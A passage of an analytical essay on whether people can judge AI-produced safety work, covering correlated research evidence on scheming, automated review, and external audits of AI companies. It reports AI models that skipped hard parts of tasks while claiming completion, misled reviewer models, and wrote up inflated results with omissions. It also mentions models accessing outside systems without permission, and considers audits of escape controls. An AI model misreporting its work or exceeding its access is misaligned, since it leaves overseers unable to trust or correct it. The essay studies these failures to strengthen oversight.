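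A further problem arises when someone combines many findings into one estimate. Suppose a developer initially thinks scheming is as likely as not, and each of ten reassuring papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI models work. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then

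0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%, a hundred times higher. Ten more papers based on the same assumption would barely lower it. Every paper could be careful and accurate about its own results, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The figures are invented, but the example of ten papers with a hidden common assumption comes from Bowkis and colleagues. AI researchers that share training data and methods would tend to share assumptions as well, and the people who review them have biases in common.

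Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current oversight methods solve either problem. Splitting an assessment into parts still leaves some that need judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, which they regard as an open question. Debate was designed for chains of deduction, in which a single false step defeats the claim. It has no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

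They have not tested their argument experimentally, and others are more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that poor evaluation also holds back commercially valuable work, so companies will work hard to improve evaluation. He adds that much safety research resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. AI could do much of that research and use it to improve oversight of more conceptual safety research. He finds this only partly reassuring, because the stakes elsewhere may be lower and the improvements may come too late.

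The disagreement is largely about how much hidden judgement ordinary experiments involve. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for bad behaviour involves deciding which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Carlsmith's optimism is reasonable if errors in those decisions usually show up when somebody repeats the experiment, but repetition will not help if everyone who repeats it makes the same decisions.

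### Write-ups that look better than the work

Current models already produce reports that are more impressive than the work behind them. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his experience, mainly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). On large, loosely specified tasks, the models often skipped the trickier parts and then reported that they had finished, with long lists of accomplishments and sometimes neat check marks. A limitations section might mention the gap without making clear that the model had simply left out part of the job.

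Greenblatt found that asking a second copy of the AI to review the work helped, but write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer, in a few cases even when he had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Reviewers' scores could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This kind of automated review has low sensitivity, even though the person who set it up very much wants to know the truth.

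He is one user, and an unusual one, because he gives models very hard tasks that are difficult to check and lets them work alone for long periods. He expects this to make these problems more common than in everyday programming. He also could not always tell whether a model had misbehaved or was merely incapable. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought something similar was very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

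Epoch AI, a research group, found similar behaviour in newer models six months later. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better training method. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After adjusting for speed, Sol's legitimate improvement was 15% of the human method's, while Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

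The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Their working notes show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye judge that the problem was what the write-ups omitted, not that they said anything directly untrue.

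The experiment covered one research problem, and Greenblatt's forecast still has months to run, so it does not refute him. It does show that a good review required access to the working notes and a check of every result, which is how Epoch's researchers caught the inflated ones. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and here the output alone would have misled a careful reader. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a 2026 paper, similarly warns against trusting an automated paper reviewer in isolation, and reports that reviewers with access to the underlying files uncovered three kinds of failure.

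Greenblatt expects companies to fix the problems that are easy to notice and measure, because those problems also hurt commercial work. He is less confident that they will fix the others. Customers will complain when a program crashes, but they may file an AI-written risk assessment and never find out what it left out. If developers respond mainly to complaints, they will first make AI more reliable on the tasks people were already checking.

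### How "cannot judge" can turn into "need not judge"

A safety team that cannot evaluate AI output needs different help from an officer who does not have to evaluate it. The officer would have no reason to use debate, and the safety team still would not know how to combine the evidence from ten correlated papers if it were threatened with inspections.

Over time, though, when nobody can judge the work, the need to judge it can weaken. For example, nobody may be able to show that a safety assessment was wrong until long after the release. A reviewer who objects then causes an expensive delay and cannot prove it was necessary, while one who approves keeps the project on schedule and runs little risk of blame. Reviewers could come to settle for assessments with the expected tests, charts and signatures, much as Ouchi expected research laboratories to rely on ritual.

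After thirty years of flying, the Nimrod's reviewers treated its safety assessment as a formality. A company that has released many models without a disaster may treat its next assessment the same way, even though the earlier models were less capable. This is a prediction about incentives, and the public evidence does not show that it has happened. Reviewers who fear a catastrophe have a strong motive to check carefully, which the county officer lacks, and that motive could last for a long time.

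### Outside auditors for AI companies

Outside audits might prevent such a decline, or become ceremonial themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems.

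In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Since the companies are doing the hiring, they will presumably also choose and pay the auditors, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there.

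A bad finding would go to the board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline. The committees only "aim" to meet by the end of January, and they may well first meet before there is an audit to discuss.

The five questions about exposure give mixed answers:

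| Question | Outside audits under the accord |
|---|---|
| Does anyone act on the content? | The board committee should, but no regulator can use the accord to make it do so |
| Does reality or an opponent answer back? | Quickly if a model breaks into an outside system; perhaps too late if it has a hidden objective |
| Does the evaluator lose if unsound work passes? | A scandal would damage the auditor's name, but a harsh report could cost it the client |
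| Does a template define adequacy? | Probably soon, and the companies will have helped to write it |
| Would a fault embarrass the evaluator's institution? | Not the auditor's, but it would embarrass the company whose board receives the report |

Based on these answers, an audit of whether the required controls exist is more vulnerable to plausible AI output than an audit of whether they stop a model from escaping. The second kind can be checked against real incidents, which an auditor who had just approved the controls would have to explain. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the government's AI task force told companies in October to report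 such incidents.

The accord also does not state who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could choose as its auditor the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. These gaps are real, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who can audit.

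Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to demand meaningful evaluation. The government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to publish it. Outsiders who don't know the criteria cannot tell whether any model could fail the review. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of a model's weaknesses would help people who want to exploit them.

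An investigation at Anthropic shows that outsiders can still publish awkward findings. METR, a group that tests AI models, had unusually deep access to the company and concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about that point, and the company had recently said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but did not work on the investigation.

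The investigators evidently did more than confirm the company's position. But the policy defines the threshold by what Anthropic itself observes or expects, so an outsider's estimate does not settle whether the company has met it. Anthropic also redacted part of the report (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Auditors hired under the accord may have less access than METR, or less freedom to publish.

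### Planted errors and random re-checks

Planting errors would directly test whether an audit can find faults. A third party could plant a flaw in a copy of a company's safety evidence, such as a disabled monitor or a test whose answers had leaked into the training data, and see whether the auditor noticed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for research, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge, and using the experts' answers as the ground truth for testing an oversight method.

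The method has worked in experiments on doctors, teachers and automated reviewers, but realistic errors are expensive to obtain. Recchia and colleagues note that expert labels for errors in long arguments take a lot of money and time. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If an auditor found 6 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Even a good score wouldn't show that the auditor could catch the strange mistakes AI might make, because nobody would think to plant them.

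Planting errors measures how well a reviewer catches them, but it gives the reviewer no reason to improve unless the score has consequences. Random re-checks can supply those consequences, as they did in Gujarat, where they were part of a package that cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. For AI audits, a second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests without seeing the first team's results. That would add perhaps a fifth to the cost of testing, plus the trouble of giving more outsiders access to confidential systems.

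Re-checks suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether a control stops a model from reaching the internet. They are much weaker for judgements about hidden objectives, because two teams that use the same methods or the same AI assistants may repeat each other's mistakes. Retesting also doesn't always check the auditor. Desai welcomes a new service that adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents to a standard security audit. These tests keep up with changes in the product, but they won't reveal that a firm is lenient if the same firm runs them each time.

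### Independent payment

Companies could pay into a common fund that assigns and pays the auditors. The reform in Gujarat changed both who chose the auditor and who paid, but the choice may matter more, since payment had a small effect in the factory audits. A fund that paid the auditors but let companies choose them might therefore achieve little.

The reform was cheap in Gujarat, where auditors needed only a day per visit and standard equipment. But few organisations can assess the controls on a leading AI model, and those that can may already work for the developers or depend on them for access. Random assignment from such a small pool would soon send the same auditors back to the same companies, and could send a company an auditor who does not understand its systems. An independent fund gives auditors more freedom to report their findings without improving their ability to detect problems.

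### Oral defence and automated checks

An officer who suspects that nobody thought about a plan can question the person who signed it. A short phone call would show whether the warehouse manager knows where people should gather if fumes drift over the assembly point. Spending 20 minutes on a call about each of 600 plans would take 200 of the officer's 1,000 hours a year. A board committee could likewise meet its auditor without the company's managers and ask what the audit did not cover.

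Evidence for oral defence is mostly indirect. Preparing for questions is harder than preparing a document, but a fluent speaker can still bluff, and an expert working in a second language may do badly. Questioning the AI that wrote a document is easier and sometimes effective. Greenblatt found that when he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. But the consultants who asked GPT-4 to justify its advice got persuasion, so an AI's answer can be a good reason to investigate further but is weak grounds for ending a review.

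Automated checks take the least effort. Software can look up every reference in a report, add up its tables and compare its telephone numbers with a directory. Many of the false citations in the consulting reports would have failed such a check. But software can't detect that a plan omits the drums in the yard unless someone has supplied that information. False alarms also take time to deal with, and most of GPT-5's warnings about altered legal briefs were false.

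A tool's design may affect how much people rely on it. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a system that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, then shows the two side by side with supporting passages. The paper demonstrates the system on one research paper and gives no accuracy figures. The teaching experts in Taiwan also scored first and seldom changed their scores afterwards, so this order may protect reviewers from bad advice while making them slower to accept good advice. It also saves little time, since the person still does the whole review. A reviewer who doesn't need the answer could enter a token score and click through to the comparison.

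### Abolishing documents that nobody uses

If nobody would act differently after reading a document, the simplest reform is to stop requiring it. This would save writers and reviewers time, and managers would no longer mistake completed paperwork for evidence that a site is safe. AI makes this reform more useful but less likely, because people complain less about a requirement that a machine can satisfy in minutes.

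It is hard to know which documents are useless. Writing a plan may teach its author something even if nobody reads it, and a dull maintenance record may become important to investigators after a crash. Studies of unread documents give reasons to suspect waste, but they do not show what would happen if the documents disappeared.

A county could test whether the plans help by suspending the requirement at a random half of its low-risk sites for two years and holding unannounced drills at all the low-risk sites. If the sites without plans did as well, the county could drop the plans and spend the money on drills. The first trial should probably exclude warehouses full of solvents. The county might keep a single page by the door of each warehouse, with the assembly point and the night-time phone number, and have an officer call the number twice a year.
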